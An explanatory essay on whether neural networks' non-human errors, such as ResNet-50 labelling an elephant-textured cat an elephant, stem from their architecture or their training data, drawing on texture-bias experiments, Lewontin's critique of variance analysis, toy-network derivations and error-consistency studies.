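# Machine errors that people do not make: alien architecture or a different training diet

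## Two explanations for errors people would not make

Artificial neural networks are programs that learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Most image recognition systems use them, as do language models such as ChatGPT. They match or beat people on many tests, yet they make mistakes that people rarely make. Researchers explain those mistakes in two ways. Some think they happen because networks compute differently from brains. Others think they happen because networks learned from different material, in a different form and toward a different goal. If so, a person who had somehow learned the same way might make the same mistakes.

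A much-discussed case comes from image recognition. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues merged a photograph of a tabby cat with a close-up of elephant skin, so that the cat kept its outline but had the texture of the elephant's skin. They gave all three pictures to ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network. It labelled the plain cat a tabby cat with 71.1% confidence, the skin an Indian elephant with 81.4%, and the merged picture an Indian elephant with 63.9%. Its next guesses for the merged picture were an indri (a kind of lemur) and a black swan.

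Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 cue-conflict images, in which shape and texture point to different answers, such as the shape of a cat with the texture of another object. They then measured *shape bias*, the share of answers that followed the shape among those that followed either the shape or the texture. People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50. The researchers used only objects and textures that all four of their networks classified correctly, so the difference was in which cue ResNet-50 followed when the two conflicted.

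On the *alien-architecture explanation*, the error comes mainly from the way the network computes. *Computers and Humans 'See' Differently. Does It Matter?*, an older popular article in Nautilus, compares image networks to an assembly line in which data move one way through a series of steps, whereas the visual cortex refines its picture through feedback loops. Unlike a one-way network, a person with a jarring first impression can look again. This is at best a partial explanation of the error on the elephant-skinned cat. Geirhos and colleagues showed people each picture for at most 300 milliseconds and then covered it with noise to keep feedback in the visual system low, and people still classified the pictures by shape.

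The *diet explanation* attributes the error mainly to what the network was trained on and what it was trained to do. ResNet-50 learned from ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. In ordinary photographs an elephant's outline and skin appear together, so a network can often get the label right from the skin alone, and training that rewards only correct labels does not push it to learn more. Children, by contrast, see cats move, turn around and walk behind the sofa.

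### What a neural network is

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. An image enters as a grid of numbers for the brightness and colour of each pixel. The first layer of the network multiplies these by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple operation such as turning negative results into zero, and passes the new numbers to the next layer. The last layer produces one number for each possible label, and the network's answer is the label with the highest number.

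The weights usually start out random, and so do the answers. During training, a procedure compares each answer with the correct label, works out which small change to each weight would shrink the error, makes those changes, and repeats this with more images. The network learns to recognize a cat without anyone entering a description of one. Popular accounts, including the Nautilus article, often add that the layers detect first edges, then contours, then whole objects. Geirhos and colleagues call this the shape hypothesis, and their merged cat is evidence against it, because a network may reach the right label by collecting patches of texture without assembling the whole animal.

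*Architecture* is the fixed structure of a learning system before training, consisting of its parts, their connections and the operations they perform. For example, the BagNet is a modified ResNet-50 in which no unit takes in a patch wider than 9, 17 or 33 pixels, depending on the version, so no amount of training will let it relate a cat's ears to a tail on the far side of the picture.

The *learning rule* is the procedure that adjusts the weights, usually gradient descent, the small-change method just described. It can affect which features a network uses. In *Teaching deep networks to see shape*, Jarvers and Neumann (2024) trained networks from scratch on artificial images in which shape, colour and texture could all predict the label. Some architectures could not learn to use shape at all. Others could but still relied on colour and texture, which Jarvers and Neumann attributed to the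 way weight changes from many images interact when gradient descent processes them in a batch.

Three further terms describe the *training diet*, which is everything supplied to a system from outside as it learns. The *data distribution* is what the examples contain and how often. ImageNet is one distribution. *Aligning deep networks with human vision will require novel neural architectures* (Serre, 2025) shows a very different one, footage from an 18-month-old wearing an eye tracker while exploring a box of unfamiliar toys. The *input format* is the form in which the system receives the examples. A network can be shown the same toy as unconnected still images or as a video in which the toy slowly turns. The *objective* is the quantity that training rewards. An image classifier is rewarded for correct labels, some other networks for predicting the next frame of a video, and a language model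 for predicting the next fragment of text.

*Inductive bias* is a learner's tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit its data equally well. Suppose every red object in a training set is round and every blue one is square. Sorting by colour then fits the data as well as sorting by shape. A learner that ends up sorting by colour has an inductive bias toward colour, which comes from its architecture and learning rule together.

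### Two cases everyone sees and two that nobody does

The learning rule is treated as part of the learner, because a brain has its own way of changing with experience. That leaves two things to vary, the learner and the training diet, which give four combinations.

| | Human diet (a moving world, handled and explored) | Machine diet (for example, labelled still photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| **Human** | Observed every day: the answer is "cat" | The counterfactual: nobody has raised a person this way |
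| **Neural network** | Experiments fill this cell in part | Observed every day: the answer is often "elephant" |

Comparing people on the human diet with networks on the machine diet cannot separate the two explanations, because both the learner and the diet differ. Testing a person on the machine diet and a network on the human diet could. Suppose each is shown a cat with the texture of elephant skin. If only the diet matters, the person would answer "elephant" and the network would answer "cat". If only the learner matters, these answers would be reversed. The causes may also combine, with a network prone to texture making the error only after training on images that can be classified by texture alone. In that case, both the person and the network would answer "cat".

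Comparisons among networks are often confounded in the same way. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, object that the models researchers usually compare differ in architecture, learning rule and objective all at once, so a difference in results can rarely be traced to any one of them. Some studies do separate the possible causes. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) treats the images, the training procedure, the architecture and the task as four possible sources of the preference for texture.

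Researchers can only approximate the human training diet. *Computational origins of shape perception* asks which starting ingredients let a network develop shape perception like a newborn's. Among the limitations it lists is that its simulated retinas do not develop, whereas a baby's acuity and sensitivity to colour and contrast increase over time. If a network fails on such a diet, its failure may therefore be due to differences between that diet and a person's.

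The diet explanation's boldest claim is about a person raised on the machine diet, which is also the harder case to test. A proper test would require a child to see only still photographs, in random order, each labeled with one of a thousand names, and to have no body with which to walk around anything. Nobody will run that experiment, so researchers use substitutes: *controlled rearing*, in which animals are raised from birth or hatching in an environment whose every input is known; people who grew up in unusual visual surroundings; and adults who learn an artificial task in the laboratory.

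### Why removing an error does not settle its cause

Retraining is the most common test of the diet explanation. Geirhos and colleagues replaced the texture of every ImageNet picture with the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and trained the same ResNet-50 architecture on the altered pictures. Its shape bias rose from 22% to 81%.

The retrained ResNet-50's shift toward shape rules out the strongest form of the alien-architecture explanation for this error, because no training diet could have produced that shift if the architecture had made shape unusable. But the result fits a combined cause as well as it fits diet alone: a network prone to using texture was trained on images it could classify by texture. Geirhos and colleagues also tested the retrained network on ordinary photographs and found that shape-based features work on them too. The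 original diet therefore did not hide shape from ResNet-50, and something in the learner contributed to the choice of texture.

The repainted images show that one unusual diet can push a network toward shape. They don't show that people prefer shape because of their own diet, since children do not grow up seeing objects in the styles of 79,434 paintings. The same limit applies to Serre's work, which uses an even stronger intervention. His group asked thousands of players of an online game to paint the parts of a picture that would help someone else recognise the object. It then trained networks with an additional objective that rewarded them for basing their decisions on the same pixels. The method worked on every architecture the group tried, and Serre concludes that the mismatch with people probably has little to do with architecture. The result shows only that these architectures can hold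 a more human-like solution once they are shown which pixels people use. Serre goes on to test whether they would find such a solution on their own, from something like human experience.

Matching behaviour can also have different sources. Bowers and colleagues borrow an example from Guest and Martin, in which a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock although the two share no mechanism. In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) designed an experiment to distinguish between possible sources of a shape bias. They reasoned that the bias should shift with the environment if it merely reflects the environment, but persist if it comes from a constraint in the learner.

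Malhotra and colleagues made artificial figures out of coloured patches and asked people and networks to sort them into five categories. In most of the experiments, two features predicted the category: the overall shape and one other, such as the colour of a single segment or the position of a single patch. Test pictures then put the two in conflict. People relied on overall shape and ignored the other feature, even when the shape was present in only 80% of the training pictures and the other feature predicted the category better. When the researchers removed the shape altogether, people mostly failed to learn the categories from local features, and they still struggled after being told what kind of feature to look for. The networks used whatever predicted the label, and used it more as it became more predictive. Networks already trained to have a shape bias lost it on the new pictures.

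So a retrained network and a person can both pick the cat for different reasons. The experiment doesn't settle whether the human preference is inborn or learned, because the participants were adults, and a preference learned in infancy and reinforced over decades would be as hard to change in a laboratory task as an inborn one. It comes closer than most to putting people on a machine's training diet, but only briefly and in adulthood. An error that survives retraining doesn't prove that architecture is the cause either, because the network may not yet have been given the right diet.

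### Who leans which way

In the 2018 paper, Robert Geirhos and his co-authors concluded that the texture bias was "not by design but induced by ImageNet training data". They described texture as a shortcut, because when it is enough to get the label right, little pushes a network to learn anything else.

R. Thomas McCoy, a linguist who studies language models, looks to their task of predicting text to explain why a model does well on some problems and badly on others that seem just as easy to a person.

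Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, also stresses what training rewards, but he counts evolution as a kind of training. Karpathy (2025) argues in *Animals vs Ghosts* that animals start life with a powerful inheritance, whereas language models start by imitating human documents. His example of this inheritance is the zebra that runs after its mother within minutes of birth. He uses the phrase "optimization pressure" in a later post, *The space of minds*, where he grants that the hardware and the learning algorithms differ too, but ranks the objective as the most important difference. He thinks the gap may be "a matter of initialization" that further training could narrow, but that the two kinds of mind may also drift further apart.

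Thomas Serre, who works on computational vision at Brown University, mainly blames the data and the objective for the mismatch in recognising objects, although the title of his 2025 talk calls for new architectures, data diets and training algorithms together. He also doubts that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, will be the final one, and his group builds networks with brain-like feedback for visual reasoning. His 2023 reply to Bowers, written with Drew Linsley, is titled *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*. His own evidence for a better diet is preliminary. Training on video to predict the next frame brought a network closer to people, but he had tried it on only one network.

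Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, leans furthest toward explaining these errors by differences in the learner rather than in the training data. He and his colleagues argue that deep networks account for almost none of the findings of experimental psychology. *Feature blindness* attributes the human preference for shape to constraints on how people learn, whereas a network follows the statistics of its data. The paper does not quite claim that the preference is inborn, since Malhotra and colleagues ask that models of vision explain how such strong biases "can be acquired".

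## Whether architecture and training can be separated

Karpathy and Bowers disagree about what matters most, but both assume that an error can come more from one cause than from another. There are two reasons to doubt this. The learner and the training diet may produce the error only in combination, in which case neither accounts for a separate share of it. And a change to the diet sometimes has exactly the same effect as a change to the architecture, so the cause of an error can depend on how someone defines the two. Neither objection makes the dispute meaningless, but each rules out a common way of stating it.

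### When the shares add up to more than the whole

Suppose researchers could measure how often each learner makes a certain mistake on each training diet. The numbers below are invented. The learner includes its starting weights, and the whole diet changes at once.

| | Machine diet | Human diet |
|---|---|---|
| **Neural network** | 40% | 10% |
| **Human** | 10% | 5% |

A network on its usual diet has an error rate of 40%, and a person on the human diet has an error rate of 5%, a gap of 35 points. If the network is given the human diet, its error rate falls to 10%, so diet seems to explain 30 of the 35 points, or 86%. If a person is given the machine diet, their error rate is also 10%, which is 30 points below the network's on the same diet, so the learner seems to explain 86% as well. The two effects add up to 60 points, or 171% of the gap.

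The sum goes wrong because most of the error needs both causes. A person on the human diet has a 5% error rate. Switching to the network alone or to the machine diet alone adds 5 points, but switching both adds 35. The remaining 25 points appear only when a network is trained on the machine diet. A researcher who starts from that combination and changes one factor at a time will attribute those 25 points to whichever factor changes first. Averaging over the two orders gives each factor 17.5 points, although changing one factor alone never lowers the error by that amount.

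Geneticists had the same argument about genes and upbringing. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974), the population geneticist Richard Lewontin imagined two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can fairly measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. If one mixes the mortar while the other lays the bricks, it is absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. He argued that when causes interact, nobody can assign quantities to the separate causes of a single event.

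The standard way around this problem is the analysis of variance, which estimates how much of the *variation* in a population is associated with differences in genes and how much with differences in environment. Lewontin objected that the result applies only to the particular mix of genes and environments in that population. For example, if the four cells of the invented table have equal numbers of observers, the analysis attributes about 40% of the variance in error rates to the learner, 40% to the diet and 20% to their interaction. If only one observer in ten had the machine diet, the learner's share would drop to about 25% and the diet's would rise to about 50%, although each learner would react to each diet as before.

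He also noted that holding one cause constant can increase the total variation, as it does here. The variance is 192 squared percentage points across the four equal cells, but 225 among observers who all had the machine diet. A survey of many networks that all learned from similar photographs would find that diet explains little, because diet hardly varied among them.

Lewontin thought researchers should study the *norm of reaction*, the table that lists the outcome for every combination of genotype and environment. The four error rates form a very small table of this kind. Dividing the difference into shares makes sense only when the effects add. If the network's error rate were 40% on the machine diet and 25% on the human diet, and a person's were 20% and 5%, the diet would account for 15 points and the learner for 20, whichever changed first. Lewontin saw little reason to expect effects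 to add in living things. When he redrew old data on fruit-fly larvae raised at three temperatures, the survival curves of the different genetic lines crossed.

Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, complained that Lewontin's examples blur the difference between an effect and a measurable factor. The invented table has the same weakness. Its "human diet" column combines motion, handling, the order of the examples and the absence of labels, so a 30-point drop there would not show which of them had caused it.

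### When new data do the work of a new architecture

The second objection is easiest to see in a network small enough to solve by hand. Suppose a picture consists of two numbers, *s* for shape and *t* for texture, each equal to +1 for "cat" and −1 for "elephant". In the training photographs, both always equal the correct label. Suppose also that texture reaches the network five times as strongly as shape, perhaps because skin fills most of the picture and the outline only a thin strip. The input is then (*s*, 5*t*). The network multiplies these numbers by weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and adds the results. A positive total means "cat".

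To get every cat exactly right, the weights must satisfy *w*₁ + 5*w*₂ = 1. The elephants give the same condition with the signs reversed. Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy it, including (1, 0), which uses only shape, and (0, 0.2), which uses only texture. If gradient descent starts with both weights at zero, every correction is a multiple of the input, so the weights can move only along the line through zero in the direction (1, 5). They stop where that line meets the condition, at (1, 5)/26. This is the minimum-norm solution, the pair closest to zero among all those that fit the data.

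Given a picture of a cat with elephant skin (*s* = +1, *t* = −1), the network outputs 1/26 − 25/26, or about −0.92, which means "elephant". If texture had arrived weakly, as (*s*, 0.2*t*), the same training would have given the weights (1, 0.2)/1.04 and an output of about +0.92, which means "cat". When texture arrives *a* times as strongly as shape, the output on the conflicting picture is (1 − *a*²)/(1 + *a*²), so the answer changes from "cat" to "elephant" as *a* rises past 1.

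The factor of five could come from the input format or from the architecture. The photographs themselves may contain a texture signal five times as strong as the shape signal. Alternatively, the two signals may be equally strong in the photographs, and a fixed first layer of the network may multiply texture by five before the trainable weights receive it. The trainable weights receive the same numbers in both cases, so the rest of the calculation is the same and the two systems give the same answer to every picture. An engineer could remove the error by changing the pictures or by changing the layer.

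Real networks are also sensitive to this sort of scaling, although they don't match the toy example exactly. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) generated artificial data with two features, controlling how reliably each predicted the label and how strongly each appeared. When both features predicted the label 90% of the time, networks relied on the stronger one. With enough amplification, they did so even when it was the less reliable predictor. Similarly, when shown pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, tended to rely on the larger object.

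Purely linear networks, like the one above, showed little bias in Hermann and colleagues' experiments. This is probably because their two features were noisy and sometimes disagreed, unlike shape and texture in the toy data, so some examples could correct a weight distorted by scale. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce the bias, and more depth made it worse. The architecture therefore determined how much the difference in feature strength, which came from the data, mattered. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), however, derives a lasting dominance of such features in linear networks when the training data are imbalanced, but its analysis assumes infinitely wide networks and simple artificial data.

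Adding noise to the training data can have the same effect as something that looks like a property of the learner. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, considered a network trained with a small amount of fresh random noise added to every input each time it appears. He expanded the training error in powers of the noise. The first-order terms cancel on average because the noise averages to zero. At the minimum, the second-order terms amount to a penalty equal to the variance of the noise times the squared slope of the network's output, averaged over the data. Up to that order, training on noisy inputs leads to the same function as training on clean inputs with a *regularizer*, a term that favours some solutions over others that fit equally well, which here penalizes steep responses. The equivalence holds only for small noise, because Bishop drops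 the higher powers.

In the toy network the slopes are the weights, so noise in the pictures penalizes large weights. On clean data, reaching (1, 5)/26 depended on the learning rule and on starting at zero. With slight noise, training ends up very close to that solution from any starting point, without relying on the learning rule.

### How far the exchange goes

The best-studied example of training data substituting for architecture concerns symmetry. A *convolutional network* such as ResNet-50 applies the same small filters at every position in a picture, so if a cat moves to the left, the network's internal responses move left with it. This property is called translation equivariance. A *vision transformer*, which cuts the picture into patches and learns how they relate, is not guaranteed to have this property, but it may learn it from training pictures in which cats appear in all parts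 of the frame.

For some idealized learners, a change to the architecture and a change to the training data can have exactly the same effect. A kernel method labels a new input according to its similarity to the training examples. *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels* (2019) proves that averaging the similarity measure over a set of transformations, such as all shifts of a picture, gives the same predictions as keeping the original measure and adding every shifted copy to the training data. In *Equivariant Neural Tangent Kernels*, Misof, Kessel and Gerken (2024) proved a corresponding result for networks: an ordinary network trained on all the transformed copies has the same expected prediction as a particular network with the symmetry built in, trained without the copies. This holds throughout training, even for inputs unlike the training data.

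That theorem concerns infinitely wide networks and the average over many networks with random starting weights. Most individual networks trained on transformed copies would not have the symmetry. In experiments with finite networks and quarter-turn rotations, Misof and colleagues found that the averaged outputs of the two groups grew closer as the groups got larger.

*The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether training can substitute for architecture in systems that people use. It measured how much the outputs of 410 image classifiers changed under tiny shifts, rotations and shears. At equal accuracy, convolutional networks and transformers did not differ significantly. More data, larger models and better training recipes reduced these changes at least as much as an architectural fix designed to reduce them. A transformer that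 first learned to fill in missing parts of pictures and then trained on rotated handwritten digits misread 1.14% of the digits. Networks designed to handle rotation misread between 0.68% and 2.28%.

Part of the explanation is that convolutional networks are less symmetric than textbooks suggest, because the steps that shrink the picture and the nonlinear operations both disturb the symmetry. The 410 classifiers also differed in size, training data and training method, so comparing them gives weaker evidence than changing only the architecture would. Gruver and colleagues also found that both kinds of network became less symmetric on pictures far from their training data, such as medical images.

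Training can no longer stand in for architecture when the data cover a symmetry only in part. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, compare this to a child who turns toys over in every direction but sees heavy furniture from only a few angles. They trained three kinds of network, including a convolutional one and a transformer, on handwritten digits rotated to eight angles. The networks saw nine of the digits at every angle and one digit at every angle except upright. All three did much worse on the missing pose than on ordinary test pictures, and training for more than a thousand passes through the data did not help.

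Using more angles did help, because the missing pose then had close neighbours in the training data. Perin and Deny's theory explains both results. The networks generalize from nearby examples, and they cannot infer that rotation preserves a tenth digit's identity from the fact that it preserves the other nine. An architecture with rotation built in would not need the missing pose. So data can replace an architectural feature when they cover nearly everything the feature would have guaranteed, but a partial sample, which is what most learners get, is a poor replacement.

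### Evolution as an earlier round of training

People and networks also start from different places. In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) argues that most animal behaviour is innate. For example, closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and pups raised by a foster mother of another species still dig the burrows of their biological parents. Zador treats evolution as a slow learning process that also extracts regularities from the world, with the number of offspring as its reward signal. An animal is then the product of two nested loops, with evolution as the outer loop and individual learning as the inner one. Training a network from random weights has to do the work of both, and he suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for it as supervised learning.

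Earlier training can give the toy network something like an inherited preference. Suppose it first trains on pictures in which texture varies at random and only shape predicts the label. The only weights that fit are (1, 0). Then it trains on the ordinary photographs, in which shape and texture agree. Its error is already zero, so gradient descent changes nothing, and it still classifies the elephant-skinned cat as a cat. An observer would describe its preference for shape as learned or innate depending on whether they had seen the first stage.

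Zador's own numbers show where the comparison fails. The human genome holds at most about one gigabyte, but listing the brain's roughly 10¹⁴ connections would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, which he puts at at least a million times more than the genome can hold. A genome can therefore pass on only rules for wiring a brain, not finished weights like those the toy network inherited. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, a follow-up to the essay, proposes that this limit acts as a regularizer and favours simple circuits that an animal can reuse. The inherited rules resemble an architecture more than a store of old experience. Zador uses convolution as an example of this kind of constraint, since its inventors drew partly on the visual system.

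The line between architecture and training is usually drawn at the start of the individual's own learning, so whatever evolution supplied counts as architecture. A person's shape bias, if it is inborn, is then part of their architecture, even though it evolved in response to their ancestors' environment. Karpathy counts evolution as training, so he draws the line much earlier. Both conventions are defensible, but an argument that switches between them can support either conclusion. The choice also affects how to classify visual illusions, which people might inherit or learn.

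Even within one lifetime, it is hard to separate what is innate from what is learned. Zador gives the example of *place cells* in young rats, brain cells that each respond to a particular location. The tendency to form these cells appears the first time a pup explores open ground outside the nest, but the locations they represent depend on where the pup has been.

### What the training data leave open

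Data can replace some features of an architecture, but not all of them. In the toy example, the weights (1, 0), (0, 0.2) and (1, 5)/26 all label every training photograph correctly, but their outputs on the elephant-skinned cat are +1, −1 and −0.92. Nothing in the photographs favours one pair of weights over another, so the pair the network learns has to depend on its starting weights, the learning rule or the way it scales its inputs.

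Zador cites the *no-free-lunch theorem*, according to which every learning method does badly on some distribution of data. Any method that learns at all must restrict, explicitly or implicitly, what it can learn. Any learning system's behaviour on data unlike its training examples therefore always depends on its inductive bias as well as on those examples.

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) used training sets in which several cues all predicted the label perfectly. On small images of simple shapes, a plain feedforward network, a ResNet and a vision transformer all relied overwhelmingly on colour. When the researchers removed colour as a cue, the networks relied on the size of the shape instead. The labels cannot explain these preferences, because they fit every cue equally well. Since three quite different architectures had the same preferences, the cause is probably something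 they share, perhaps gradient descent or the way pixels encode colour.

These results rule out the extreme version of each explanation. No training data can guarantee that every learner will make a given mistake, because some learner will always fit the same data differently. Architecture alone determines few specific mistakes. ResNet-50, for example, switched from relying on texture to relying on shape when it was retrained. Training data can still explain a particular error if learners as different as a transformer and a person would all make it after the same training.

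### A question that experiments can answer

Lewontin thought that the purpose of analysing causes was to find out which interventions would work. He warned that a simple change of environment could transform a trait even if it were entirely heritable in some population, meaning that genes accounted for all of its variation. Otherwise, he wrote, inborn errors of metabolism would be incurable, and they are not. By the same reasoning, even if differences between the learners accounted for all of the gap between people and networks on some test, a change of training diet might still remove the error.

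The question can therefore be restated as which interventions, of what size, remove a given error, and whether the effect persists out-of-distribution (on inputs unlike the training data). In the invented table, switching the network to the human diet lowers the error rate by 30 points, replacing the network with a human learner on the machine diet also lowers it by 30, and changing both lowers it by 35. These statements don't conflict, because none of them is a claim about what share of the error comes from architecture or from training.

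An intervention changes one thing and holds the rest constant, such as altering the training images but keeping the network, or swapping the architecture but keeping the images. The sizes of two interventions are harder to compare. One added photograph and a 25-fold change in the strength of texture have no common unit, so "the diet mattered more" often has no clear meaning even after both experiments. Lewontin made a related complaint about the analysis of variance, which measures genes and environments only by their effects on the outcome. A small effect may mean that the environment barely changed or that the organism barely responds to it. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by varying the cause in steps, recording both how much they changed it and how far the error fell, and looking for the point at which the answer flips. In the toy network, the answer flips when texture becomes weaker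 than shape.

The toy network also shows why persistence needs a separate test. Weakening texture from 5*t* to 0.2*t* corrects its answer on the elephant-skinned cat. So does leaving the scaling alone and adding one picture to the training set, a cat with elephant skin and the label "cat". With that picture added, the weights must satisfy both *w*₁ + 5*w*₂ = 1 and *w*₁ − 5*w*₂ = 1, which only (1, 0) does. Either change gets the ordinary conflicting pictures right, but weakening texture only makes the error rarer. On a picture with elephant texture thirty times as strong as any in training, the network with weakened texture gives about −0.19 and answers "elephant" again. The network trained on the extra picture still gives +1 because it no longer relies on texture.

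Put this way, the two explanations make different predictions about a given error. If the diet explanation is right, modest changes to the data, input format or objective should remove the error across many architectures, and it should not return on unfamiliar inputs. If the alien-architecture explanation is right, the error should persist through large changes to the diet and disappear after some small change to the network's structure. If either kind of change easily removes the error, it fits the invented table, and the question "architecture or diet?" has no single answer for it.

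## Comparing the errors of many trained networks

Comparing the mistakes of networks that other people have already trained takes much less computation than training a new network for every intervention. These networks differ in architecture, data and objective, so the pattern of their mistakes gives a first indication of which of these matter. Networks with different architectures that learned from the same photographs should make the same mistakes on the same pictures if those mistakes come mainly from the training diet. If the mistakes come mainly from the architecture, they should differ between types of network.

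### Measuring whether two observers err alike

Two observers can each misread 20 pictures out of 100 without any overlap, so their error counts alone don't show whether they make the same mistakes. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) proposed measuring *error consistency*, the extent to which two observers err on the same items beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. They used Cohen's kappa, a statistic from the social sciences for agreement between raters.

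Suppose a person and a network classify the same 100 pictures. The person gets 80 right and the network 60. Both are right about 55 pictures and both are wrong about 15, so their *observed agreement* is 0.70. This measure only considers whether each answer is right or wrong, so if the person calls a cat a dog and the network calls it a teapot, they count as agreeing.

Some of that agreement would happen by luck. If the mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 of the pictures and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, for an *expected agreement* of 0.56. Kappa divides the agreement beyond that level by the most there could be:

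κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.70 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.32

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a kappa of 1 means that both observers are right and wrong on exactly the same pictures. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, proved that for two equally accurate observers, kappa can be read as the share of answers that one observer copies from the other while answering the rest independently.

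Kappa corrects for chance but still depends on accuracy. In the example, one observer is right on 80 pictures and the other on 60, so they must disagree on at least 20, and kappa cannot exceed (0.80 − 0.56) / 0.44, or about 0.55. If one observer makes no mistakes, kappa is zero whatever the other does. A low kappa can therefore mean that two observers make mistakes on different pictures, or only that one of them makes mistakes much more often.

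### Sixteen networks and ten people

In the 2020 experiments, Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet with ten people who saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories. The pictures were cue-conflict images, line drawings and silhouettes (objects filled in with black).

In all three experiments, the networks agreed with one another more than people did. The highest kappa between any two networks, 0.79, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, although they have 121 and 18 layers and connect them differently. On the cue-conflict images, the average kappa was 0.33 between two people but 0.07 between ResNet-50 and a person. AlexNet, a network from 2012, reached 0.08, so years of work on better architectures had not made the networks' errors any more like people's.

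Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and networks very likely use different strategies, but the accuracies weaken that inference. If the shape counts as the correct answer, people got about 78% of the cue-conflict images right on average and ResNet-50 got 18%. Given these accuracies, kappa cannot exceed about 0.12, so the observed 0.07 is more than half the maximum. ResNet-50 differed from people on these images mostly because it got so many of them wrong, which the measured shape bias had already shown. Silhouettes allow a fairer comparison, because people recognised 75% of them and ResNet-50 recognised 54%, so kappa could reach about 0.55. They were also the only set of altered pictures on which networks with higher ImageNet accuracy agreed better with people.

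The measured agreement among the networks is more reliable. All sixteen got between 12% and 27% of the cue-conflict images right, so differences in accuracy barely limited their kappas with one another.

### The same photographs or the same network

A year later, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison on a much larger scale. The study recorded 85,120 trials from 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures, including blurred, rotated and noisy ones, and gave the same pictures to 52 networks. The best networks now matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the sets. But they still got different pictures wrong than people did, and most of them got the same pictures wrong as one another, whatever their architecture or training objective.

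Geirhos and colleagues suggested that this happens because networks that learn from similar pictures find the same shortcuts. A more flexible architecture would not change that, since it can use the same shortcuts. If they are right, two different networks trained on the same pictures should agree more than two copies of one network trained on very different pictures. ResNet-50 should also agree more with a flexible network than with one whose architecture cannot use the same features.

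To test them, they compared ResNet-50 with four other networks. These were VGG-16, an older convolutional network; another ResNet-50, trained on the repainted ImageNet pictures; ViT-S, a small vision transformer; and BagNet-9, the BagNet that sees only patches nine pixels wide. The table gives the kappa for each pair.

| ResNet-50 compared with | Sketches | Stylized pictures | Line drawings | Silhouettes | Cue conflict |
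|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, same photographs | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-50, repainted photographs | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| ViT-S, same photographs | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| BagNet-9, same photographs | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

In every column, changing the training pictures lowered agreement more than replacing ResNet-50 with VGG-16 did. On stylized pictures, the two architectures had a kappa of 0.56, and the two ResNet-50s only 0.09. Part of that gap probably comes from a difference in accuracy again. The second ResNet-50 was trained on pictures repainted in the same style, so it presumably recognised many more of them than the first, which alone would lower kappa.

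Silhouettes hardly fit the pattern, with kappas of 0.71 and 0.67. Geirhos and colleagues note that the difference is small but don't explain it. The lack of texture cannot be the whole reason, because line drawings also lack surface texture and their kappas were 0.68 and 0.10. Accuracy may explain it, since ResNet-50 recognised 54% of silhouettes but only 14% of line drawings, which left far more room for retraining to separate the two networks on line drawings. The silhouette test also used only 160 pictures, too few to tell 0.71 from 0.67.

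The last row is the best evidence that architecture matters. BagNet-9 learned from the same photographs as ResNet-50, yet on sketches and silhouettes it agreed with ResNet-50 less than the retrained ResNet-50 did. On the other three sets, the retrained ResNet-50 agreed less. The changes in the first two rows were also unequal, because repainting every training picture is a much bigger change than swapping one ordinary convolutional network for another. The table shows that the choice among the flexible architectures engineers normally use matters less than the training pictures. But an architecture that cannot relate distant parts of a picture makes different errors whatever pictures it is trained on.

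In a regression across all 52 networks, training set size had the clearest association with human-like errors. Transformers also agreed with people slightly more than convolutional networks did. The training objective had no significant effect on its own, but its effect varied with the size of the training set.

CLIP, which learned to match 400 million images from the web with their captions, agreed with people more than any other network did, with an average kappa of 0.28 against 0.21 for ResNet-50. It differs from ResNet-50 in data, objective and architecture, so Geirhos and colleagues tried to find out which was responsible. They relabelled ImageNet with CLIP's own answers and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels, but this brought little improvement on any measure. Training a ResNet-50 with CLIP's image-and-caption objective gave very poor accuracy on the altered pictures. They found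 a clear interaction between architecture and objective, so dividing the credit between the two would be as arbitrary here as in the invented table of error rates.

On five of the 17 sets, including sketches and silhouettes, people were more accurate than the networks, and the more accurate networks also erred more like people. On the other twelve, where the networks were more accurate than people, higher accuracy brought no such improvement. These results also seem to support the diet explanation, but arithmetic accounts for at least part of them. The maximum possible kappa rises as a network's accuracy approaches people's and falls once it exceeds theirs. According to *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026), a network's kappa with people must approach zero as its accuracy on the altered pictures approaches 100%.

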